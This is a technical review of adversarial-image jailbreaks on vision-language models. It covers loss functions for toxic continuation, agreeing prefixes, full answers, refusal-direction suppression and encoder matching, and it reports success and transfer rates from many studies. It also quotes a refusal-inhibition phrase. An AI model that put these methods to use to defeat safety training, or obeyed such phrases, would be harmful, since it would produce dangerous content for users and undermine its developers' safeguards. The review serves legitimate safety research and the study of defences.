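Giving the benign-to-toxic term more weight can make the writing worse. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the grammar and coherence of the answers from 1 to 10, ignoring harmfulness. On InstructBLIP, success stayed high at every mixing weight they tried, but the answers became more aggressive and obscene, sometimes turning into long runs of profanity, and the fluency score fell. One would expect this if the model were learning to produce the target words. On LLaVA-1.5, fluency stayed high throughout, while success dipped slightly once the benign-to-toxic term passed its best weight.

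GPT-4o rated how naturally the text read, not whether it answered the question, so a high fluency score is no evidence of compliance. The low scores on InstructBLIP are more informative, because they suggest that some answers counted as successes were of little use to anyone who wanted instructions.

### Transfer to other models

Kim and colleagues also tested images made on one model against other models. On AdvBench, switching from the continuation image to the mixed one raised the success rate from 47.9% to 61.2% when the image was made on InstructBLIP and tested on MiniGPT-4, and from 69.4% to 80.0% in the opposite direction. These two models use the same type of image encoder and the same language model, Vicuna-13B.

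The original LLaVA, with a different encoder and a language model from the Llama 2 family, is a harder test. Across three test sets and two source models, the mixed image scored between 0 and 4 points higher than the continuation image, and on AdvBench neither image exceeded 15%. The transfer table includes no clean-image rates, so it doesn't show whether either image affected LLaVA. These results are consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that jailbreak images mostly work on close relatives of the model they were made for. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* attributes such failures to overfitting, in which the image's pattern adapts too closely to one surrogate model.

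A co-author's publication list, *CV Wonjun Lee*, which includes work from 2026, lists the paper as a preprint. Later research on how images affect refusal doesn't address the paper directly, but it provides better ways to test the paper's claim.

### Looking for refusal inside the model

One way to find out whether an image affects refusal is to measure the model's internal state. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, took harmful requests and recorded the vector $h$ that the model computes at the last token of the input. They averaged these vectors separately for requests the model refused, giving $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, and requests it answered, giving $\mu_{\text{jail}}$. The direction from one average to the other is

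$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert}.$$

For any image, they then calculated how far adding it moves the vector along this direction:

$$s = (h_{\text{with image}} - h_{\text{text only}})^{\top} d.$$

In the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, $s$ was larger for harmful requests that the model answered than for those it refused, and close to zero for harmless inputs. This also held for a group of four adversarial attacks, including the gradient-based version of HADES, a method that Kim and colleagues classify as toxic continuation. Subtracting the shift during inference made the model safer, which suggests that the shift helps cause the harmful answers.

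This is some evidence that such images can affect refusal, though it isn't decisive. HADES adds its optimized pattern to a picture that already contains harmful scenes and words, so those may cause much of the shift. The other three attacks in the group don't use gradients. Measuring $s$ for Kim and colleagues' continuation and mixed images would be more informative, since both start from the same innocuous photograph.

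Such a comparison needs a clean image as its baseline, because any picture can change how often a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, added a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning mode both on and off, which made 22 settings. The blank image clearly changed the tendency to refuse in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The share of harmful requests refused fell from 61.8% to 29.3% for one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B and rose from 87.2% to 95.4% for another with different safety training. Kim and colleagues compared their attacks with a clean image, so the gains in their table are not just the effect of adding a picture.

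The harmless requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would also be a good test of the toxic-continuation argument. In the 14 settings where the blank image clearly changed refusal on both sets, the two refusal rates always moved in the same direction, as they would if the image changed the model's general threshold for refusing. An adversarial image that lowers refusal generally should make the model answer more of the harmless requests it wrongly refuses. An image that only makes the model continue hateful text should have little effect on these requests, or should produce insults instead of harmless answers.

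## What does training towards an agreeing answer achieve?

An image trained to draw an agreeing answer can make a model comply with most of the harmful requests in a test set, including many that the optimization never used. In one hand-judged test, compliance rose from 4% to 92% on a VLM whose language model had extensive safety training. But the model sometimes agrees without giving a real answer, and the images rarely work on other models.

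Training towards an agreeing answer puts a harmful request in the user's message, unlike the corpus and benign-to-toxic losses, so the image has to change the model's response at the point where it would normally refuse.

### One loss, two kinds of target

Affirmative-prefix and full-answer targets use the same standard likelihood loss, $-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid x, q_i)$, where $a_i$ is the agreeing answer to request $q_i$. A prefix target is usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request.

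A prefix target leaves the rest of the answer open. The probability of an opening $a$ is the total probability of every answer that begins with it:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = \sum_{c} p(a\,c \mid x, q),$$

where $c$ runs over all possible continuations. As Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, a study of text attacks, point out, this sum includes the answers an attacker wants but also incomplete and sarcastic ones, and the loss rewards them all equally. A full answer removes that freedom during training. In exchange, it ties the image to one wording out of many that would serve the user just as well.

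### From text suffixes to images

The prefix target became standard through attacks on text models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes a chatbot comply when appended to a harmful request. They considered targeting a complete harmful answer but saw two drawbacks. Such a target treats one text as correct when the model might be more likely to write another that is just as good, and it fits only one request, whereas they wanted a suffix that works for all requests.

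Zou and colleagues trained the suffix only to produce the opening of an agreeing answer, expecting that a model that had begun to agree would go on to supply the content. The opening restates the request because a suffix that only had to produce "Sure" could do so by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. They note that Carlini and colleagues, who attacked through images, often needed to specify only the first target token. With the longer opening as the target, the text attack produced harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna.

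In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained images towards agreeing answers, using AdvBench's requests and agreeing openings. These were a proxy for their ideal target, the answers the model's base version gave before safety training, because an attacker may not have that version. They attacked a LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat and judged its answers to 100 held-out requests by hand, counting any reasonable attempt to fulfil a request as a success.

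With an ordinary photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the model complied with 4% of the requests. An attack image at a limit $\varepsilon$ of 4/255 raised this to 76%, and images at 8/255 and 16/255 both raised it to 92%. A text suffix trained for the same purpose reached 82%. The 2023 corpus attack has only toxicity scores for a LLaVA of this kind, so there is much better evidence of compliance for the prefix target. However, the held-out requests come from the same list as the training requests, and most share a "tell me how to" format.

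*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) used the same loss with only 25 AdvBench requests. On 100 others, the images succeeded 92% of the time on both MiniGPT-v2 and a MiniGPT-4 built on LLaMA-2, though answers that merely restate the request also counted as successes. Images trained for a single request succeeded on it only about 77% of the time. Niu and colleagues infer that harmful requests are closely related, which makes it easier to attack many together than one alone.

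Training towards an agreeing answer was much less effective when one change had to work on many pictures. The researchers added the same limited change to every photograph in a category, such as pictures of bombs, and tested it with five other requests and ten photographs per category. Success rates ranged from 0% to 38%, averaging about 12% on MiniGPT-4 and 15% on MiniGPT-v2. The loss still targeted the same agreeing answers, so the high rates in the main experiment depended partly on full control of the image.

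### Why an opening can carry the rest of the answer

Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, make this case for text models. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2023 corpus attack.) They split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into two factors:

$$p(h \mid q) = p(h_1 \mid q)\; p(h_{>1} \mid q, h_1).$$

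Training can bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. If the probability of the rest given that first token stays high, anything that restores the first token also restores the rest of the answer.

Several of their experiments suggest this happens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its answers with one of five refusing phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. A refusing opening therefore produces most of the safe behaviour even without safety training. They also fed harmful answers to both versions and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities differed far more at the first few tokens than later.

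Qi and colleagues offer two reasons why safety training might change little beyond the opening of an answer. People who write example answers have no reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes the model's own answers, and nearly all of its answers to harmful requests soon begin with a refusal, so the training has little effect on what follows a harmful opening.

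Prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's answer, gives a rough idea of how much the opening affects the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered harmfully without prefilling, but when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Most of the effect came from the first few tokens, but even with 40 tokens, more than two in five answers turned out harmless.

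The team then trained the model further on examples that begin harmfully and switch to a refusal. Afterward, prefilling succeeded less than 5% of the time at every length tested. The success rate of the suffix attack, which uses an agreeing-prefix target, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. This supports the idea that the target exploits shallow safety training. But about half of the added safety examples had no harmful opening and just gave the model more practice at refusing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deeper safety training.

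Later work suggests that the shallowness is more in the model's behaviour than in its internal information. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a 2025 study of text models, took partly written answers and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction was clearer the later the marker came. The state at ordinary generated tokens was much less informative. So the model can have a strong internal signal that an answer is harmful and still continue writing it.

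Newer training methods can also suppress unsafe answers beyond the opening tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 9.0 with its staged method, compared with 3.3 with standard preference training. The staged method also made the models more robust to prefilling. An image that only gets the model to begin an agreeing answer should achieve less on a model trained this way, although none of these studies tests images.

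### Agreement without an answer

To see what happens after the opening of an answer, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 suffix attacks with the usual target on four text models, using 50 AdvBench requests, and labelled every answer by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model. When attacks failed, Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused and instead gave answers that were incomplete or unfaithful to the request. An incomplete answer might restate the request and stop. In one unfaithful answer, a model agreed to explain how to plant a bomb and then gave gardening advice.

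When the researchers prefilled the whole target opening, which is equivalent to reducing the loss to zero, direct refusals disappeared but the failure rate remained high, so the optimizer was not the main problem. They suspect that developers had trained newer models to recover after this particular opening. The researchers then used search to choose other prefixes.

These results look much worse for the attacker than the 57.0% that Qi and colleagues measured by prefilling. The prefilled text may explain part of the gap. Qi and colleagues used the start of a harmful answer, while Zhu and colleagues used only an agreement and a restated request. A model is probably more likely to give a harmful answer when the prefilled text already contains part of it. The two teams also used different requests and judges, so the size of this effect is unclear.

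Images can fail in the same way. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the success rate stayed at 90% when pixel changes were limited to 32/255 but dropped to 64% when pixels could take any value. After looking at the failures, they suggest that the image had overfitted to the proxy, so the model reproduced the opening used in training without answering. This explanation fits another of their attacks, in which they trained images to make the model print one fixed sentence whatever the user asked. The exact text was the real goal there, and the unconstrained image succeeded every time.

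Chen and colleagues see a similar problem across attacks on VLMs, which often produce answers that get past safety filters but contain little harmful substance.

### One phrase or many

If the image overfits to a phrase, varying the phrase should help. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina et al., 2025) tested this on four VLMs with two images, each trained to make the model give an agreeing reply to any question, safe or harmful. For the first image, the target reply was always "Sure, here it is". For the second, it was drawn at random from a set of agreeing replies. Neither target restated the request.

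The table gives the percentage of harmful SafeBench requests whose answers the classifier Llama Guard judged unsafe. For the second row, the researchers placed the phrase at the start of the model's answer and used no adversarial image.

| Attack | Phi-3.5-Vision | Llama-3.2-Vision | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Phrase inserted as text | 40.1 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 45.3 |
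| Image, one phrase | 20.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 43.2 |
| Image, many phrases | 93.4 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 87.3 |

On Llama and Qwen, the one-phrase image produced about three times as many unsafe answers as inserting the phrase directly. If the image only made the model begin with the phrase, it should do no better than inserting it, so the image must also change what the model writes afterwards. The account based on text models doesn't cover this effect. On Phi, the image produced only half as many unsafe answers as the inserted phrase, even though Rahmatullaev and colleagues report that trained images consistently made models begin with the phrase.

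Training on many phrases helped on all four models, and more than quadrupled the rate on Phi. The team explains that variety prevents overfitting to one phrase. Memorizing one wording then helps little, and the phrases all express agreement. However, the paper describes the targets as affirmative phrases in some places and as malicious answers in others. If some contained harmful content, that could explain part of the gain.

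Llama Guard classified each answer without the request. A bare "Sure, here it is" would contain nothing to flag, so empty agreement probably did not inflate these rates. But the classifier could not assess whether an unsafe answer was relevant to the request.

*VisInject* (2026) still trains its images towards a single target phrase. It averages the loss over different phrasings of the user's question so that the phrase appears however the user asks.

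### Full answers as targets

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest study of request-conditioned targets, on more than 40 open VLMs. They used three sets of request-answer pairs:

- AdvBench supplied 416 training pairs. Every answer begins with "Sure" and restates the request, which makes these prefix targets.
- Another 416 came from dialogues in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. The team selected and edited them by hand so that the replies complied.
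- The largest set had about 48,000 generated training pairs on 51 harmful topics. Claude 3 Opus wrote the requests, Llama 3 Instruct wrote 20 answers to each, and Claude picked the most harmful. The team kept only pairs that Claude then rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness, and removed caveats from the answers.

They attacked 30 of the VLMs one at a time, and every image jailbroke the model it was trained on. This took fewer than 500 optimization steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. The VLMs may have been easy targets, because building a VLM can undo some of the language model's safety training, and none of them had received further safety training after the image encoder was added.

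The main judge was Claude 3 Opus, which rated sampled answers from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and helpful). The researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 100%. In later experiments on closely related models, the attacked model scored about 87.5%. This corresponds to an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, not the share of requests the model answered.

The paper reports that the choice among the three target sets made no difference to whether images worked on other models, but it does not compare the quality of the answers each set produced. The main single-model results come from AdvBench, while those on closely related models come from the generated answers, so their scores can't be used to rank the sets. The AdvBench results do show that a prefix target can lead to answers a judge considers helpful, even though the training text contains no help.

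### Why the images seldom work on other models

Schaeffer and colleagues' single-model images had at most a slight effect on other VLMs, even those with the same image encoder or language model. The team then trained images on eight models at once by summing the losses. Each image worked on all eight and took about as many steps as an attack on one model, but still failed on every model outside the group.

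The images transferred only to very closely related models. The researchers built four VLMs from the same starting weights and trained three of them on additional data. An image made for the model without the additional data raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. An image tested on a later version of its own model, after two more passes through the training data, scored about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. Images did not transfer to a model with the same starting weights whose makers had first trained the connector between encoder and language model separately. Training an image on eight closely related models produced nearly the maximum score on the model left out, except when that was the one with the separately trained connector.

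Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that images have too many degrees of freedom. By their rough count, a typical text suffix has at most $10^{100}$ possible settings, while their images have about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so much choice, the optimizer can find an image that works on eight models by exploiting peculiarities of those eight. This would explain why attacking eight models together was no harder than attacking one. But adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, and even a 32×32 colour image has about $10^{7{,}400}$ settings, so a large number of settings can't be the whole explanation.

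*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different cause. Suppose a network computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ reads out the answer. A second network can compute the same function from a different representation, $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, with the read-out $Q^{T}w$. Any change to the input $x$ changes both outputs equally. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the second change to the first has mean 0 and variance $1/H$. With 4,096 dimensions, the second change is typically less than 2% of the size of the first, and its sign is random.

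On this account, text is the shared input to VLMs, while an image acts more like a change to one model's internal representation. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained text suffixes on pairs of VLMs from the family that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, also training on AdvBench. Some suffixes reached a 100% success rate on models outside the pair, although the same suffix could fail completely on others. Images trained on AdvBench had not transferred within this family, so the agreeing target can't be the only reason they failed to transfer.

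Other attempts to transfer images trained on agreeing answers had mixed results:

| Study | Models used for training | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Three versions of MiniGPT-4 | Direct harmful answers to 59% of requests on mPLUG-Owl2, 28% on LLaVA, 25% on MiniGPT-v2 and 6% on InstructBLIP |
| Rahmatullaev and colleagues, one phrase | Three of their four VLMs at a time | 31.4% on LLaVA-1.5 (18.5% without an attack), and 2.3% to 5.0% on the others (1.9% to 3.4%) |

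Niu and colleagues report no rates without an attack, which makes their figures hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the figure for LLaVA is close to the baseline they found across their own VLMs. In Rahmatullaev and colleagues' test, only LLaVA-1.5, the model with the weakest refusals, showed a clear increase.

Gupta and colleagues did make images that transfer, but only between VLMs whose representations were closely aligned after the projector. The "highly similar" models in the earlier study may have shared this alignment, which would explain why training the connector separately was enough to prevent transfer.

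## Can the loss push refusals down instead?

An attacker can write a loss that penalizes refusal instead of rewarding a compliant answer. Combining such a penalty with a target answer has worked well against text models, in one case raising the success rate from 2% to 58%. There is much less evidence for images, partly because image attacks meant to suppress refusals often use a loss that rewards something else.

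Refusals make an attractive target for a penalty because they vary so little, whereas a useful answer could begin in countless ways.

### Penalizing refusing words

The simpler kind of refusal suppression lowers the probability of listed phrases such as "sorry, I cannot". Let $p_{w,t}$ be the probability that the model writes phrase $w$ at position $t$ of its answer, given image $x$ and request $q$. The loss is

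$$L_{\text{word}}(x) = -\sum_{w}\sum_{t}\log\big(1 - p_{w,t}(x,q)\big).$$

This loss is a simplified version of the one *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used against text models. It levels off at zero. Reversing the sign of the usual likelihood loss would also lower these probabilities, but that loss has no lower limit, so the optimizer could keep reducing it by making an already rare phrase rarer.

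Neither version specifies what the model should write instead. For a single refusing token with probability $p$, the derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ is $p$ with respect to that token's logit and $-p\,p_j/(1-p)$ with respect to the logit of another token with probability $p_j$. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes up every other token's logit in proportion to how likely that token already is, whether it begins a useful answer or a description of the picture.

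In an invented example of how this can go wrong, a model refuses a request 90% of the time, answers it usefully 2% of the time and writes something irrelevant the other 8%. The attacker finds an image that cuts refusals to 10%. The table shows two possible results, assuming refusal is a single event with one probability.

| Outcome | Before | After, mostly irrelevant | After, mostly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
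| Refusal | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Useful answer | 2% | 18% | 82% |
| Irrelevant text | 8% | 72% | 8% |
| Loss, in nats | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the middle column, useful and irrelevant answers keep their original ratio of one to four, so 64 of the 80 freed percentage points go to irrelevant answers. The loss is the same in this column and the last, and a judge that only looks for refusing phrases would also score them the same. The model might also refuse in words that aren't on the list.

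### Results from text attacks

Zhou and colleagues avoid some of this problem by adding the penalty to an agreeing-prefix loss, so the probability taken from refusals can shift to agreeing prefixes. They ran the suffix search of Zou and colleagues with both the combined loss and the original one, on five text models and three sets of harmful requests. The combined loss had a higher success rate, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, in all 15 comparisons. The gain ranged from 3 to 35 percentage points and averaged about 16.

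The share of answers without a refusing phrase rose by about 13 points on average. It didn't rise much more than the HarmBench success rate, which suggests that the penalty didn't mainly replace refusals with irrelevant text. But Chen and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier often accepts harmful text that doesn't match the request, so some of the successes may be irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues' own examples include answers that agree without helping.

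The combined loss also gives extra weight to the first tokens of the agreeing answer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. (The printed formula puts these weights inside the logarithm, where they would only add a constant, so the researchers presumably weighted each token's loss instead.) The researchers report that their attack beat the original at every penalty strength they tried, apparently including zero. If zero was included, the weighting alone accounts for some of the gain.

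### A refusal direction inside the model

The other kind of refusal suppression acts on the model's internal state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran text models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the internal vectors for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction:

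$$\hat r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

They calculated a candidate direction at each layer and at several token positions, then picked the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. To remove this direction, they replaced every internal vector $h$ with $h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers on a test set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one about the benefits of yoga.

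Because this experiment involves no target answer, it helps show where the probability taken from refusals goes. On 159 HarmBench requests, removing the direction from the weights of three Qwen models raised success rates from 7–10% to 78–84%. After the same change, three Llama-2 models had success rates of 61–80% without the default system prompt, but 4–23% with it. At least the Qwen models seem to have mostly tried to answer once refusal was removed.

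An image can't edit the weights, but an attacker can penalize the same quantity:

$$L_{\text{dir}}(x) = \sum_{h} \big(\hat r^{\top} h(x,q)\big)^2,$$

where the sum runs over internal vectors at chosen layers and positions. This loss is zero when the state has no component along the refusal direction. It constrains one dimension out of thousands and leaves the others free. Arditi and colleagues chose a direction whose removal did little damage, whereas an optimizer might lower this loss by making the model misread the request.

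Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, added such a penalty to text attacks and called the method IRIS. They also replaced the standard agreeing target with the answer the model gives when the refusal direction is removed. They tested the method on 50 AdvBench requests, optimizing a separate suffix for each. On Llama-3, the usual loss succeeded 2% of the time and the new loss 58%, as judged by Llama Guard 2. With the penalty and the standard agreeing target, the rate was 50%, so most of the gain seems to come from the penalty. A mixture of the penalty and the target worked better than either alone.

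Suffixes made on Llama-3 also transferred better. Success on Vicuna rose from 12% to 82%, though on Llama-2 it reached only 8%. Combined with a different search method, the new loss raised the success rate on GPT-4 from 14% to 52% but lowered it from 70% to 56% on a version of Mistral hardened against jailbreaks.

Images trained this way might not transfer as well. If Gupta and colleagues are right that an image acts like a change to one model's internal representation, penalizing a direction within that representation would not help the image work on other models.

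Later work also questions whether there is only one direction to suppress. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds that they differ, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses. Removing directions still left several components of refusal in place. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model to begin its refusals in more varied ways can weaken attacks that remove a single direction. Such training would presumably also make a list of refusing words less complete.

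### An image target that only sounds like refusal suppression

*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) reports that in VLMs, the gradient of a harmful target often conflicts with the model's safety behaviour. This is a reason to try targeting refusal in image attacks too.

An image attack from 2024 is easy to mistake for an example of this. Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt*, train an image on sentences of two kinds, which they call affirmative prefixes and negative inhibitions. The negative inhibitions are instructions not to refuse, such as "Not answer the question with 'I am sorry...'". But the image objective is

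$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid x),$$

with the user's message left empty. This is a corpus loss with a different corpus. It rewards the model for writing an instruction against refusing, and nothing in it lowers the probability of a refusal. When a target sentence quotes "I am sorry", the loss even makes those words likelier at that point. The researchers expect the image to make the model respond positively to any request, but the loss doesn't test this during training.

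They chose this corpus because they thought that images trained on specific harmful content were too narrow. Their rerun of the 2023 corpus attack supports this. On LLaVA-1.5, an image trained on hate speech raised the success rate for hate-speech requests from 5.3% to 43.6%, while the rate for malware requests fell from 32.6% to 22.5%. In one example on MiniGPT-4, such an image led the model to answer a malware request with hate speech, as one would expect if the image only makes the model produce text like its corpus.

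The full attack's success rate averaged 68% on MiniGPT-4, 79% on LLaVA-1.5 and 68% on InstructBLIP, compared with 37% to 43% with no attack. However, the attack also has ChatGPT rewrite each failed request up to five times, and without the rewriting the success rate dropped by up to 49.5%. Replacing the trained image with an ordinary panda photograph also lowered success, so the trained image contributes. Ying and colleagues tried two other corpora, which did worse, but never tested the agreeing sentences separately from the instructions against refusing.

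*DIVA* (2026), an attack on VLMs that generate text by diffusion, uses the same loose description. It presents its loss as a way to steer the model away from refusals, but the loss's target is a short opening that agrees to the request.

### Moving a VLM's internal state

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JailBound*, come much closer to the internal kind of refusal suppression. For each layer that combines image and text, they train a linear classifier to separate inputs the model treats as safe from those it treats as unsafe. The classifier gives a boundary, a unit vector $v$ perpendicular to it and an average distance $\varepsilon$. The main loss moves the internal state $h$ across the boundary:

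$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert h_{\text{attacked}} - (h - \varepsilon v) \rVert^2.$$

A further term rewards movement perpendicular to the boundary. As printed, it points in the opposite direction from the main loss, presumably by mistake. Another term limits the size of the change to the image and keeps any added text fluent. None of the terms contains a target answer.

The main version of JailBound optimizes an image and a text suffix together, but JailBound also reports results for the image alone. The table gives success rates on MM-SafetyBench in per cent.

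| Model | No attack | Image only | Image and text together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 73.1 | 82.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.7 | 54.8 | 91.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57.7 | 74.0 | 97.2 |

The image alone eliminated 33% to 38% of the failures on each model, so the large differences in its final success rates mostly reflect the models' different baselines. The effect varied by topic. On Qwen2.5-VL, success rose from 6% to 48% for privacy violations but only from 12% to 20% for hate speech, and on Llama-3.2 it fell from 75% to 65% for fraud. The method optimizes the image for a particular request, so these results don't show that one image would work on many.

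The researchers removed each part of the loss in turn, but only for the joint attack. The success rate fell from 91.4% to 82.7% without the main loss, and to 85.8% without the term for movement along the perpendicular. Either term can move the state across the boundary by itself, so neither result isolates the effect of suppressing refusal.

Dropping the limit on changes to the input raised the success rate to 95.2%, but the relevance of the answers, which GPT-4o and human raters scored from 0 to 5, fell from 4.67 to 3.48. Song and colleagues describe these answers as irrelevant or unhelpful. As in the invented example, the attack got past more refusals while the answers became less useful.

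A classifier trained on safe and unsafe inputs could capture either harmfulness or refusal, so its boundary may not track refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes evidence from text models that the two have separate internal representations, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. Wei and colleagues likewise argue that jailbroken VLMs often detect harmful intent but fail to refuse.

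### The missing test on images

None of these image studies adds a penalty on refusing words to an attack while keeping everything else the same, and no ablation of that kind is well known. The closest is a study of defences. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) trains a model against simulated attacks whose loss combines a target answer with a contrast between agreeing and refusing answers. Dropping the target terms from both the attack and the defence, and keeping only the contrast, made the defence worse. Because both sides changed and the study measured how well the defended model held up, the result is weak evidence about which loss makes a stronger jailbreak image.

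An image can at least affect a model's internal refusal signal. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) measured a refusal direction in Qwen3-VL-32B. When the attacker replaced the harmful object in a picture with something else, the signal almost disappeared in the later layers, even though the request still concerned the harmful object. This attack uses no gradients. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) uses optimization for the opposite purpose, training small changes to an image so that a VLM refuses harmless questions. This objective is easier to write down than one that suppresses refusals, because the attacker can specify the refusals the model should produce.

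Even a blank image can affect the refusal signal. Zhang and colleagues traced this effect in five models, and in three of them it appeared before the answer began. In the one model where they altered only the internal state at the last input token, the change reproduced about half of the shift in refusal.

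## What happens when the image is matched to harmful content inside the image encoder?

Matching an image to harmful content inside the encoder makes a VLM treat an innocent-looking picture as if it showed, for example, a weapon or a drug. When researchers combined such pictures with vague typed requests, two early VLMs gave harmful answers in about 60% to 87% of trials. The picture seems mainly to supply the subject of the request. There is little evidence that it makes the model more willing to comply in general.

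### A loss that stops at the encoder

In *Jailbreak in pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) choose a harmful target, compute its embedding $H_{\text{harm}}$, and search for an image whose own embedding is as close to it as possible:

$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \big\lVert \mathcal{E}_v(x) - H_{\text{harm}} \big\rVert_2.$$

The attacker needs only the weights of the image encoder, because the formula doesn't involve a request, an answer or a language model. Many VLMs use a public image encoder, often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* also compares embeddings, but it uses those of the model's output.

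Leaving out the language model also reduces the computation the attack needs. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) calculate in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* that the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in four open VLMs. On Qwen2.5-VL, their encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes.

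If the match is perfect, the projector receives the same vectors it would get from the target picture, so for any given prompt the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities. Optimization can therefore disguise a harmful picture, but a perfect match can't make the model more compliant than the undisguised picture would.

### Splitting a request between text and picture

Shayegani and colleagues split each harmful request in two. The typed half is vague, such as "teach me how to make these stuff", and the image supplies the thing in question. They compared four targets for the image:

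- the embedding of harmful words, from CLIP's text encoder
- the embedding of a picture of those words, which the model has to read
- the embedding of a picture of the harmful object
- the embedding of a picture that shows both the object and the words

They tested LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 on eight categories of forbidden content. Each category had eight images and two typed prompts, and they collected 25 answers for each pairing of image and prompt. The table gives average success rates in per cent and Perspective API's toxicity scores for LLaMA-Adapter V2's answers.

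| Target | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, through the text encoder | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Picture of words | 84.9 | 60.4 | 33.2 |
| Picture of the object | 84.9 | 60.8 | 36.3 |
| Picture of both | 87.0 | 63.3 | 46.7 |

The success rates of the three picture targets differ by only two or three percentage points, and each category seems to have had just two images per target, so their ranking means little. LLaMA-Adapter V2 gave fewer harmful answers, but the researchers attribute this to its weaker image understanding and don't consider it safer.

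The images matched to words through the text encoder serve as a rough control. They were used with the same prompts and produced almost no harmful answers, so the prompts alone don't explain the other results. The paper gives no success rate for the undisguised target pictures, so it is unclear how close to 87% they would have come.

The labelling is also hard to interpret. According to the main text, three volunteers who hadn't seen the prompts marked answers that were harmful for the category. But according to an appendix, the researchers did the labelling themselves and required the answer to do what the prompt asked, which nobody could check without seeing the prompt.

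### A subject, or a willingness to comply?

Shayegani and colleagues suggest that the model takes the image as the subject of the vague question. The question itself contains nothing to refuse, and text-only safety training may not cover a forbidden subject shown in an image.

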